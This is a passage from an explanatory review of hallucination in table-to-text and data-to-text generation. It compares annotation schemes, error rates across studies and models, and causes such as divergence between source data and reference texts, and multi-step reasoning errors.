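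In the earlier Northport example, the false half-time lead is a "word error" in the two older schemes, "incorrect" for Kasner and Dušek, and an "evident conflict" in RAGTruth. All four labels are compatible with an intrinsic hallucination. The sold-out crowd is "not checkable" for Kasner and Dušek and "baseless" in RAGTruth, whatever the attendance was. Under Thomson and Reiter's rules, however, an annotator would look up the attendance and mark a word error only if there were empty seats.

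Misleading statements can be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on what they imply. The source contradicts the implication that the Nokia comes only in black, so that claim is intrinsic. In another of Kasner and Dušek's examples, a text states that someone "used to be" a television actor, which suggests that she has died. The data give only her occupation and date of birth, so the implied claim is extrinsic.

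Grammar mistakes and damaged characters are not hallucinations, though they add to the totals. None of the four schemes has a category for omission. Sundararajan and colleagues counted sentences with omissions separately, and Kasner and Dušek told their automatic judge to ignore omissions and reasonable rounding.

### News summaries

The best-known counts of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination come from news summaries. Maynez and colleagues paired each of 500 BBC articles with four model-written summaries and the journalist's own, making 2,500 pairs. Three trained annotators marked the hallucinated words in every summary and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as having one kind of hallucination only if all three annotators gave at least one word that label.

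By this strict rule, 17 to 20 per cent of each model's summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination and 63 to 72 per cent an extrinsic one. Fewer of the journalists' summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination (7 per cent), but more contained an extrinsic one (73 per cent).

The annotators then judged whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true, using Wikipedia and Google where necessary. For about 94 per cent of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, they did not unanimously answer "true". The share was 90 per cent for the best model, BERTS2S, the only one of the four that started from pretrained weights. The figure of over 90 per cent given earlier comes from these results. However, the annotators judged whole summaries, so one false addition made a summary count as a failure even if its other additions were correct. The share of individual additions that were false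 could therefore be lower.

These proportions may not hold for tables. Each BBC reference is the opening sentence of its article, and the rest of the article often doesn't repeat what that sentence says. Models trained on these pairs were therefore trained on many unsupported references, whereas ToTTo removed unsupported material from its references. A one-sentence news summary also contains few figures, while a game report may contain dozens, each of which the model can get wrong. Contradictions are therefore probably a larger share of the errors in table summaries. RAGTruth gives a more direct reason for caution. The same six models wrote responses for all its tasks, and annotators found hallucinations in 69 per cent of the data-to-text responses but only 28 to 31 per cent of the news summaries.

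### Models trained on tables

Thomson and Reiter tested their scheme on 21 basketball stories averaging 289 words, seven from each of three neural systems published between 2017 and 2020. Three paid annotators who followed basketball checked every story, and the researchers combined their annotations by majority vote. They found 418 errors, or about 20 per story. *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that even the best story had 7 errors.

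Sundararajan and colleagues examined four T5 models with 60 million to 770 million parameters, all fine-tuned on ToTTo. Each model described the same 754 tables about politics, which gave 3,016 sentences. One of the researchers annotated all of them, and a second person checked a sample.

| Category | Basketball stories | ToTTo sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 (44%) | 39 (7%) |
| Name | 105 (25%) | 71 (13%) |
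| Word | 80 (19%) | 233 (44%) |
| Date | – | 36 (7%) |
| Context | 19 (5%) | 26 (5%) |
| Not checkable | 6 (1%) | 10 (2%) |
| Non-English characters | – | 80 (15%) |
| Other | 3 (1%) | 33 (6%) |
| No majority among annotators | 21 (5%) | – |
| **Total** | **418** | **528** |

Extrinsic hallucinations may have been more common than "Not checkable" errors, which make up only 1 or 2 per cent of the errors in both studies. In the basketball stories, annotators would have classed most false additions as number, name or word errors once they had looked up the facts. The published totals do not distinguish these additions from contradictions.

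The low figure for ToTTo is better evidence because annotators there were supposed to mark details missing from the input as not checkable. Many of the word errors are plain contradictions. Three of the four models wrote that Dan Maffei had defeated Ann Marie Buerkle in an election, although the table gave him 103,807 votes and her 104,374. In another sentence, a model gave a Bulgarian party 58,860 of 164 seats, using the number of votes as the number of seats.

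But some word errors are extrinsic. All four models called Sanetomi Sanjō the longest-lived prime minister of Japan, though he was the shortest-lived. The highlighted cells they received gave only his own lifespan, 53 years and 352 days, which is not enough to rank him. The full table contradicts the claim, so the error would be intrinsic if the whole table counted as the source.

Between 13 and 18 per cent of each model's sentences contained an error from the table above. Another 29 to 32 per cent had no such error but omitted something, so omissions were more common by this count. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of errors fell from 162 to 103, but the share of sentences with no fault of any kind rose only from 47 to 51 per cent.

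### Prompted models

Kasner and Dušek gave 500 inputs from their QUINTD-1 test set to each of three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and to GPT-3.5. One hundred crowdworkers annotated 20 outputs each, and GPT-4 annotated the same outputs separately. The crowdworkers found at least one error in 76 to 86 per cent of each open model's outputs, and GPT-4 found at least one in 89 to 94 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the crowdworkers found at least one error in 61 per cent of outputs and GPT-4 in 76 per cent.

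This study's "incorrect" and "not checkable" categories correspond closely to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, so it shows most clearly how the balance between the two changes with the data. The table shows how many errors of each kind crowdworkers marked per output, averaged over the three open models.

| Domain | Incorrect | Not checkable | Tokens per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 4.71 | 1.90 | 164 |
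| Health charts | 1.80 | 0.49 | 79 |
| Ice hockey games | 1.28 | 0.84 | 80 |
| Phone specifications | 0.50 | 1.00 | 126 |
| Wikidata facts | 0.11 | 1.01 | 46 |

Contradictions outnumbered additions in the weather, health and hockey texts, whose sources are mostly numbers, while additions were more common in the texts about phones and Wikidata entries, whose sources describe a particular product, company or person. Given a short Wikidata entry on the company Driven Brands, Llama 2 added a founding year, a headquarters and a list of brands. Given data on a hockey game that the home team, Kristall Saratov, lost 1–5, it wrote that the team had won.

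Across all five domains, outputs averaged 1.68 incorrect facts and 1.05 uncheckable ones. More than half of the incorrect facts came from the weather forecasts, so uncheckable facts could easily have outnumbered incorrect ones in a test set with less weather and more Wikidata.

In RAGTruth, 26 per cent of GPT-3.5's data-to-text responses and 28 per cent of GPT-4's contained a hallucination, compared with 84 to 95 per cent for Mistral and the three Llama 2 models. Larger models were not always better, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Annotators marked 9,290 hallucinated spans in the 6,198 data-to-text responses.

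Niu and colleagues found that baseless information was considerably more common than conflict across their three tasks, especially in question answering. They show the split for each task only in a chart, without exact figures for data-to-text. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives character counts for the other two tasks, in which baseless information makes up about 93 per cent of the hallucinated text in question answering and 66 per cent in news summarisation. Neither figure is a safe estimate for the restaurant overviews, where many errors concerned opening times and attributes such as parking. The rule about null values also puts some of those errors in the baseless category that an annotator who read null as "no" would not have marked at all.

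### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The difference in output length alone could account for most of the gap between the 15 per cent error rate of fine-tuned T5 models and the 80 per cent rate of prompted 7-billion-parameter models. If each sentence in a ten-sentence report had an independent 15 per cent chance of containing an error, 80 per cent of the reports would contain at least one. The ToTTo models also had an easier task, because someone had already chosen the cells for them to describe. The two rates therefore do not establish that the older, smaller models were far more accurate.

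Output length affects error counts within a single study too. The open models in Kasner and Dušek's test made about five times as many errors per weather forecast as per Wikidata description, but only 1.4 times as many per token.

Whether annotators count errors or outputs containing errors can change which kind of hallucination looks more common. Crowdworkers found more incorrect facts than uncheckable ones in Llama 2 outputs, at 1.57 and 1.25 per output. But more outputs had at least one uncheckable fact (57 per cent) than at least one incorrect fact (53 per cent), because the incorrect facts were concentrated in fewer texts. The rules for counting a single mistake can also change the results. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill. Thomson and Reiter count one wrong name, where another scheme might count two wrong numbers.

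The balance of intrinsic and extrinsic errors depends on the annotator. For the phone descriptions, crowdworkers marked twice as many uncheckable facts as incorrect ones, while GPT-4 marked nearly three times as many incorrect facts as uncheckable ones in the same descriptions. A difference in this balance between two studies may therefore come from the annotators rather than the models.

### Newer models

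Song and colleagues repeated the QUINTD-1 test with models from 2025, using the same inputs and four categories. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The table gives the number of errors per output, with all categories combined, for models that received only a prompt.

| Domain | Three open 7B models (2023) | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 32B | GPT-4.1 |
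|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 9.09 | 3.37 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Health charts | 3.08 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Ice hockey games | 2.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Phone specifications | 3.19 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Wikidata facts | 1.49 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| **Average** | **3.87** | **1.32** | **1.02** | **0.57** |

The newer open model made about a third as many errors as older ones of nearly the same size. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 errors per output, so at least 43 per cent of its outputs had none. Contradictions fell sharply. The three large models in the study averaged between 0.14 and 0.50 incorrect facts per output, while GPT-4 had counted 2.8 to 3.2 per output for the open models of 2023. Fine-tuning on WebNLG lowered the overall average number of errors for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 but raised it for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

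In a March workshop talk, *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, Dušek (2026) likewise reports that newer models do better on this kind of data, though worse in languages other than English. He adds that the remaining errors are subtler, and that the error rate is still fairly high on tables from new Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 date from spring 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these counts probably overstate the errors of the best current systems. They are a better guide to the small open models that people can afford to fine-tune.

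## Why fine-tuned models add facts that the data lack

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate reference texts, whose writers often knew more than the source contains. A reporter at the Northport game could see the crowd, but the box score has no field for it. When a reference contains facts that its source lacks, researchers call the mismatch source–reference divergence. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the drummer Michael Dahlquist in WikiBio. His infobox lists his birth, death, occupation and instrument. The reference adds that he played in the band Silkworm, which is true but is not in the infobox.

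Mahapatra and Garain trace divergence between source and reference to how people build datasets. Many datasets, such as RotoWire, take the source and the reference from different places. Even annotators who write references directly from the data draw on their own background knowledge. Prose also tends to be looser than a compact record. In one of Mahapatra and Garain's examples, the reference calls a video game fun, which no field in the source supports.

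Fine-tuning on reference summaries that contain facts missing from the source data trains a model to add such facts. The facts it adds depend on which continuations it assigns high probability, and those probabilities come in large part from pretraining.

### How the loss rewards unsupported facts

Suppose that 40 per cent of the references in a basketball dataset name the venue, that no source has a venue field, and that nothing else in a source helps to predict which references will name it. After the final score, a reference either goes on to name the venue or ends the sentence. Let q be the probability that the model gives to naming it. The average loss at this point is

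L(q) = −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q).

The derivative of the loss with respect to q, the probability of naming a venue, is −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.4. So the model that minimises the loss gives a probability of 40 per cent to naming a venue, even though it has no information about venues. Its loss is 0.67. A model that gives only 1 per cent to naming a venue has a loss of 1.85, nearly three times as much, so training raises that probability.

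The same argument applies to injuries, attendances and anything else that reporters mention but the data lack. A larger model or training set doesn't help, because the 40 per cent comes from the references, and better training only brings the model closer to that figure.

Once the model starts to name a venue, it has to pick one, and other fields may help. If the source marks Northport as the home team and the training set includes many Northport home games, the model can learn the name of the arena. The claim will then usually be true, though still extrinsic. Nothing in the source indicates the attendance at last night's game, so the model can only assign probability to figures like those in the references.

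How often the output names a venue depends on the decoding strategy. For three cases, the table compares the share of references that name a venue with the share of generated summaries that would.

| Decoding | 5% of references | 40% of references | 60% of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.3% | 31% | 69% |
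| Nucleus sampling, total of 0.9 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable continuation, so it adds a fact that most references contain and generally omits one that only a minority contain. A minority can be enough, however, if the other references are split between several continuations. If 40 per cent of references name the venue at this point, 35 per cent end the sentence and 25 per cent give the day of the game, greedy decoding always names the venue. Once the model has written "at", it has to name a venue to complete the sentence, so it writes the most probable name, even if that name has a probability of only 5 per cent.

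Sampling keeps rare additions, and a long report has more places for them than a short one.

### How much divergence the datasets contain

Dhingra and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether WikiBio references contained only information that a reader could infer from the table. Three workers judged each table and its reference, and the majority decided that 62 per cent of the references added something. The workers' agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) because they sometimes differed over what a reader could reasonably infer, so the true figure could be quite different from 62 per cent.

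Models trained on these references add facts too. Filippova (2020, *Controlled Hallucinations*) trained an ordinary encoder–decoder model on WikiBio without cleaning the data. Human raters judged 51 per cent of its sentences faithful, or 67 per cent if "mostly faithful" ones count. The "mostly faithful" sentences often contained ordinary inferences, such as that someone born in Paris is French.

For RotoWire, Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimated that about 40 per cent of the content of the summaries does not map directly to any record in the game's tables. One reference reports that Dwight Howard was back after missing 11 games with a knee injury, and that he was supposed to play only 24 minutes. Wang sorted the unsupported sentences in a random sample of 30 games by type:

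| What the sentence is about | Share |
|---|---|
| History, such as recent games and career highs | 44% |
| The team's schedule | 21% |
| Events during the game | 15% |
| Judgements inferred from the statistics | 15% |
| Totals over several players | 6% |

The last two types make up about a fifth of the sentences, and a reader could derive at least some of them from the box score. Under the definition of extrinsic hallucination used here, the unsupported share of the content is therefore probably closer to a third than to 40 per cent. The schedule sentences help to explain why a system with no data on future games wrote that the Phoenix Suns would play next in Boston. Reports often end by mentioning the next game, so a model trained on them does the same.

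Divergence can also lead to contradictions. Wang quotes a generated sentence in which the Houston Rockets trail by eight at half-time, outscore the Denver Nuggets 59–42 in the third quarter and win "on the road". The model was imitating how reporters narrate games. But the table marks the Rockets' players as the home side, so "on the road" is an intrinsic hallucination.

The WikiBio and RotoWire figures are not comparable, because the WikiBio figure counts references with any added fact, while the RotoWire figure measures how much content is added. If 40 per cent of the content of a typical 337-word game report is unsupported, nearly every RotoWire reference must contain at least one added fact.

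Parikh and colleagues designed ToTTo to keep unsupported facts out of its target sentences. Annotators first deleted whatever the table and its titles did not support, and they were allowed only to delete at this stage so that they could not add facts of their own. They then replaced unclear pronouns with names, and a second group corrected the grammar.

The deletions changed 85 per cent of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. About 40 per cent of the text had to be removed, even though Parikh and colleagues had selected sentences that shared numbers, cell contents or links with a table.

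### Evidence that divergence does harm

Removing unsupported sentences from the training references is the most direct test of whether they cause models to add facts. When Wang did this for RotoWire and retrained three models, the share of facts extracted from their summaries that matched the table rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points. This measure covers only claims that correspond to a type of record in the table, such as points or rebounds, so it misses invented injuries and schedules, where cleaning should make the most difference.

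Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They fine-tuned models with QLoRA and sorted the test examples of three datasets into five groups by divergence. Their formula for divergence is

div(s, r) = 1 − LCS(s, r) / max(|s|, |r|),

where |s| and |r| are the lengths of the source and the reference in words, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. All six models that they tested in this way scored lower on factual consistency as divergence rose.

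This evidence is weaker than it seems. The model never sees the test reference, so a reference that diverges from the source cannot cause an error. Divergent examples may simply be harder. At least one of the four automatic measures also compares the output with the reference instead of the source, so a faithful output can lose points when the reference diverges.

The same researchers reached opposite conclusions about model size in two papers from 2024. In the earlier one, larger models within a family were often less faithful, and small models handled divergence better. In the later one, larger models did better on both counts. The earlier paper measured faithfulness by the probability a BART model assigns to the output given the source, which may penalise unusual wording as well as errors. The later paper used four other measures, a different decoding strategy and a human check against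 the source data, in which the larger model made fewer errors in seven of nine comparisons. Larger size therefore probably helps a little, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add facts.

### Likely continuations and stored knowledge

Models trained on ToTTo add unsupported facts even though the dataset has little divergence, so divergence is not the only cause. Parikh and colleagues had people judge 500 outputs from each of their two best models, and the judges rated 76 and 74 per cent as faithful, compared with 94 per cent of the human-written references. Some of the models' errors contradicted the table, but others were plausible additions, such as "first", that the table did not support.

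Such phrases come partly from the decoder's language prior, its expectation of what usually comes next in a text. Bayes' rule separates the prior from the influence of the source. If s is the source, y is the text so far and w is a possible next word, then

p(w | s, y) = p(w | y) × p(s | y, w) / p(s | y).

The first factor, p(w | y), is the prior, which is the probability of w given the text so far but not the source. The remaining ratio measures how well w fits the source. Suppose the text so far is "She was born in". If the source gives her birth month as May, the ratio is high for "May" and close to zero for every other month. If the source has no information about her birth, the ratio is about 1 for every month, so the probability of each month is about equal to its prior.

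Filippova compared two models with the same architecture, one trained on pairs of sources and references and the other on the references alone. The model with the source should normally predict the reference better, but it does worse on words that the source doesn't support. Suppose a reference begins "is a French writer" and the source lists the profession but not the nationality. After "is a", the model with the source gives most of its probability to "writer". The model without the source keeps some probability for nationalities, because biographies often mention them, so it predicts "French" better. Filippova used this difference to find unsupported words in training data.

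A pretrained model already has a prior, a set of expectations about what a text will say, learned from billions of sentences. Fine-tuning changes this prior, so a model trained on game reports comes to expect mentions of venues and injuries. The model also has parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights, which can supply a correct value where the prior alone would supply only a plausible one.

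Fine-tuned models can add false facts when part of the source is missing from their training data. Parikh and colleagues trained one version of a model without the page and section titles. Given cells about a 1939 match in rugby's Currie Cup, this version described "the first Scottish Cup". Given cells about the role of Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*, it named the actor as someone called Harris, while the version with titles correctly named Michael Pillarella. Both versions had the same references, but the source supported less of each reference when the titles were missing.

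### Training on facts that are new to the model

Some researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up in general, because it is being trained to give answers it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions made from Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Benedict located?" The model had to answer from memory, with no source to read.

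One study first tested what a model already knew. For each question, the researchers collected 170 answers from the model, using ten different prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, and as known otherwise. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it became worse at other questions. A linear formula describes the results well (R² = 0.86):

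test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Suppose half of a training set is unknown. Early in training, the model has learned most of the known half and little of the unknown half. If it later learns all of the unknown half, U rises to 0.5 and the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy on such a set fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

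Long training on unknown facts alone also made the model worse at recalling facts that it had known well. It correctly answered only 56 per cent of the questions that it had originally got right every time under greedy decoding. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, which supports the idea that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers in general. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews related work in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones.

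These results apply only partly to summaries of structured data. A fact that the model did not learn in pretraining does no obvious harm if the source contains it, because the model can copy it. For example, no pretrained model has learned that Reyes scored 31 points, but a reference summary that includes the figure trains the model to copy it from the points field. The results apply more directly when the reference includes a fact that the model can neither find in the source nor recall from pretraining, such as the size of the crowd. Even then, summarising differs from answering a question because the model can usually leave the subject out.

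Training time matters as well. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did almost no harm if they stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Most of the damage came later, in runs of 50 passes. Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned their data-to-text models for only three passes. Different datasets and settings mean the numbers are not strictly comparable, but memorising new facts is probably a minor cause of additions in models trained so briefly.

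A model can quickly learn that reports mention crowds, because thousands of references share that pattern. Learning which crowd attended which game takes many passes, but the venue argument doesn't depend on that kind of memorisation.

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and did not test long texts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that most later studies also relied on questions without a source. One finding it reviews does fit the venue example. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it cannot answer, its response resembles the answers to the unknown questions in its training data. Similarly, a summariser with no information about the crowd would describe one like those in its reference summaries.

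### A direct test on tables

In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on tables. Their main model was LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each blank, instead of writing from left to right.

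The experiment tested LLaDA on 500 ToTTo examples. Each prompt contained zero to ten demonstrations, each a different table with its human-written description. A copy of LLaDA was also fine-tuned with QLoRA for one pass through 5,000 training examples. BLEU measured each output's similarity to the reference, and an entailment model estimated how well the source supported it.

| Demonstrations | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | With QLoRA: BLEU | With QLoRA: entailment |
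|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

Adding five demonstrations to the prompt almost doubled LLaDA's BLEU score, from 11.3 to 22.0, but lowered entailment from 0.78 to 0.52. The model's weights did not change, so the examples alone were enough to bring its outputs closer to the references while making them less faithful to the source.

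Fine-tuning with QLoRA gave the highest BLEU score in the study, but its effect on entailment varied. The large drop occurred only with one demonstration. With five or ten, the two versions were nearly level. For the one-demonstration case Merimi and colleagues also give the probability of contradiction, and the remainder must be "neither":

| Verdict of the entailment model | LLaDA | With QLoRA | Change |
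|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the output | 0.630 | 0.355 | −0.275 |
| The source contradicts the output | 0.013 | 0.068 | +0.055 |
| Neither | 0.357 | 0.577 | +0.220 |

About 80 per cent of the lost support (0.220 of 0.275) went to "neither", the class for extrinsic hallucinations, and the rest went to contradiction. The paper's full results give the first figure as 0.623, which barely changes the split. Contradiction remained rare but rose to five times its earlier level.

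The true share of extrinsic errors may be higher still, because the entailment model can score them as contradictions. One source gives the year, title and role for the film *Irupatham Noottandu*, but no actor. LLaDA wrote that Sivaji Ganesan played the role, and the fine-tuned version named Suresh Rajikumar. The source doesn't contradict either name, so both errors are extrinsic, but the entailment model gave each sentence a contradiction probability above 0.999.

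Merimi and colleagues also classified 30 outputs per model by hand, using three demonstrations:

| Category | LLaDA | With QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 47% | 27% |
| Entity substitution | 23% | 40% |
| Off the topic or repeating the prompt | 10% | 10% |
| Other unsupported content | 40% | 37% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent, so some outputs must be in more than one category. The entity substitution category mixes intrinsic and extrinsic errors, because a "substitution" here can mean a name that differs from the one in the reference, as with the two actors, when the source has no name to replace. The rise in substitutions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning mainly causes contradictions, which would conflict with the entailment scores. The samples are also small, so the change from 23 to 40 per cent, a difference of five outputs, could easily be due to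 chance.

The choice of source could explain much of the result. Merimi and colleagues used only the highlighted cells of each table as input. Parikh and colleagues had found that 82 of 100 sampled ToTTo references needed the page title, which often holds the name of the person or team. Without the title, a reference that the full source supports becomes divergent. In two of the three examples that Merimi and colleagues print, the reference names an actor and the input does not. One of these is about the film *Kids in Love*. The reference gives the part of Evelyn to Alma Jodorowsky, but LLaDA gave it to Maisie Williams and the fine-tuned version gave it to Colin Hanks.

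If most of the training pairs were like these, fine-tuning rewarded the model for naming people it had no information about, just as in the venue example. The demonstrations in the prompt would have set the same pattern. Even a perfect copy of such a reference would contain a name that the source doesn't support, so BLEU and entailment scores would diverge.

The entailment scores also need caution, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the outputs are faithful. With three demonstrations, the much older GPT-2 averaged 0.30, although the annotators found none of its 30 outputs faithful. The study also covers only one dataset and one fine-tuned model, of an unusual design, so it doesn't establish that QLoRA makes summarisers less faithful in general. Repeating it with the page titles included would show how much of the drop came from fine-tuning and how much from the missing names.

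## Why models contradict the data they were given

Some contradictions are copying mistakes, such as writing 18–4 for a record of 18–5. Many others arise because no single field contains the claim, so the model has to work it out. For example, the model wrongly writes that Northport led at half-time, even though the source contains all four numbers it needs. An invented attendance figure is a different kind of error because the source has no attendance field to copy from.

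### A claim as a series of steps

Finding out who led at half-time takes seven steps:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Look up Northport's first two quarters | 28 and 22 |
| 3–4 | Look up Eastvale's first two quarters | 30 and 24 |
| 5 | Add Northport's points | 50 |
| 6 | Add Eastvale's points | 54 |
| 7 | Compare the totals | Northport trailed |

Small error rates add up quickly when a summary compares and totals figures instead of copying them. Suppose a claim takes seven steps, and a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The probability that all seven steps succeed is 0.98⁷, or 87 per cent. A report with five such claims needs 35 correct steps, and the probability of that is 49 per cent.

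*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise models data analysis as a product over steps. A step succeeds only if its data are sufficient and consistent and the model draws the right result from them. A definite answer is usually an extrinsic hallucination if the data are missing, and an intrinsic one if the data are present but the model draws the wrong result from them.

The 87 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because a mistake does not always change the verdict. There are twelve ways to pick the right team but the wrong quarter in a single lookup, such as using Northport's third quarter instead of its second. Six of them still have Northport trailing, five put them ahead and one gives a tie. If half of all lookup errors are harmless, the chance of a correct verdict rises to about 90 per cent. Mistakes are less likely to be harmless when a claim gives an exact figure.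 "Northport outscored Eastvale by 10 after half-time" also takes seven steps, but almost any mistake changes the 10.

Errors are also correlated. A model that confuses the labels of the second and third quarters will probably do so for both teams. It then gets 53 for Northport and 50 for Eastvale, and writes that Northport led.

A model may also skip the calculation and guess from the final score that the winning team led at half-time. Winning teams usually have, but the guess is wrong for this game. A reader can't tell from the text whether the model added incorrectly or didn't add at all.

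Error rates also depend on which claims a model makes. Onderková and colleagues found fewer errors on their new tables than on an older benchmark, partly because the models made simpler claims about them, such as "France is in qualifying group D", which needs only one lookup. A low error rate can therefore result from either good reasoning or claims that require little reasoning.

Word order adds a further difficulty, because a model that writes from left to right sometimes has to produce a number before the words it depends on, and cannot go back to correct it. *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a medal table in which Colombia has three silver medals and Canada has one. In a sentence saying that Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada, the "2" depends on "silver" and "Canada", which come after it. Similarly, the model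 has to produce "led" or "trailed" before "at half-time". Models that write out their working before the summary are less constrained, because they can finish the calculations before they start the sentence.

### How individual steps fail

The simplest failure is to take a value from the wrong row or column. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) traced errors in descriptions of ToTTo's politics tables to the tables. One table, on the 2014 US Senate elections, puts all of a state's candidates and their vote shares in a single cell. For Alaska, the cell gives Dan Sullivan 48.0%, Mark Begich 45.8% and Mark Fish 3.7%. A fine-tuned T5 model wrote that Sullivan defeated Begich 45.8% to 3.7%. Both figures are in the source, but 45.8% is Begich's share and 3.7% is Fish's.

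*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) calls these mistakes data referencing errors. It reports them across different models, in JSON, CSV and Markdown, and in question answering, claim checking and ToTTo descriptions. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer of them. Specialised training that improved the models' final answers did little to reduce these errors, so looking up data accurately seems to be partly a separate skill from producing the right answer.

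A model can also swap one entity for another or reverse a relation. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* gives examples of both from small models. Given a triple that lists 15 ministries for Slovakia ("Slovensko"), Tiny Aya wrote that Slovenia has 15 ministries. Given a triple in which a character called Rákosníček is voiced by Ferdinand d'Este, Gemma 4 E2B wrote that Rákosníček voices Ferdinand. Only position distinguishes the subject of a triple from its object, so a model that confuses their positions can reverse the relation without changing either name.

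Models also reverse election results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that models tend to describe the first person named as the winner. Joseph Haslet, whose name was in the title of one table, lost the 1804 and 1807 elections for governor, but all four models they tested wrote that he had won both.

Models can get arithmetic and comparisons wrong even when they have found the right rows. *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables* (Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, 2021) includes descriptions of a table that gives four systems' accuracy on two language tests. On one test, the best system, concat, scored 76.2 and CADec scored 72.2. A fine-tuned BART model wrote that CADec was "within 3 points of the best model", although the gap is 4.0. Another version of BART wrote that a third system did slightly better than concat on both tests, when it actually scored 9.8 and 11.0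 points lower.

A model has to compare each pair of neighbouring values to state a trend correctly. "Eastvale scored less in every quarter" fits the first three quarters (30, 24 and 20) but not the last (22), so a model that overlooks the last score can get the trend wrong.

Calculated numbers are also hard to check. *EpiNarrate* (2026), a paper on a system for summarising epidemic projections, names "untraceable arithmetic" as a common failure of generated summaries. The summary gives a number that matches no row in the source, and the reader cannot tell whether the model invented it or calculated it without showing how.

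### Headers and flattening

Flattening a table can separate values from the labels that explain them. In the study by Sundararajan and colleagues, all four models misinterpreted a column in an election table that was headed only "±" and gave each party's change in seats since the previous election.

Another source held four cells from a table on a 1996 congressional election in Washington, DC: the names Eleanor Holmes Norton and Sprague Simonds, the party name "Republican" and the figure 7.54 per cent. Each cell had its column header, but nothing in the source showed which cells shared a row. Llama 2 wrote that Norton won with 7.54 per cent and that Simonds received 22.38 per cent. In the full table, Norton has 90.00 per cent and Simonds has 7.54 per cent, and the figure 22.38 does not appear.

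Despite these examples, a direct comparison found no significant difference between formats. Howcroft, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the impact of data representation on neural data-to-text generation*, gave models the same facts as triples and as pairs of field and value, using two datasets of short inputs. The texts were judged by 72 people. GPT-4o and Llama 3 got no more than 3 per cent of the facts wrong in either format. Both datasets are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

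The results are compatible because both of Howcroft and colleagues' formats keep each value next to its label, while Norton's source did not show whose percentage it was. Preserving the links between values seems to matter more than the punctuation used to mark them.

### Early tests of reasoning over tables

The first large test of derived claims was LogicNLG. Chen and colleagues built it from 7,392 Wikipedia tables, with about 37,000 sentences, each requiring some inference. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT models on it, and graduate students judged samples of 200 sentences. Only slightly more than 20 per cent of the best model's sentences were logically correct.

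The best model ordered events and compared two entities well, and handled counts and superlatives reasonably well. It did much worse with "only" and "unique", and it could not calculate sums or averages.

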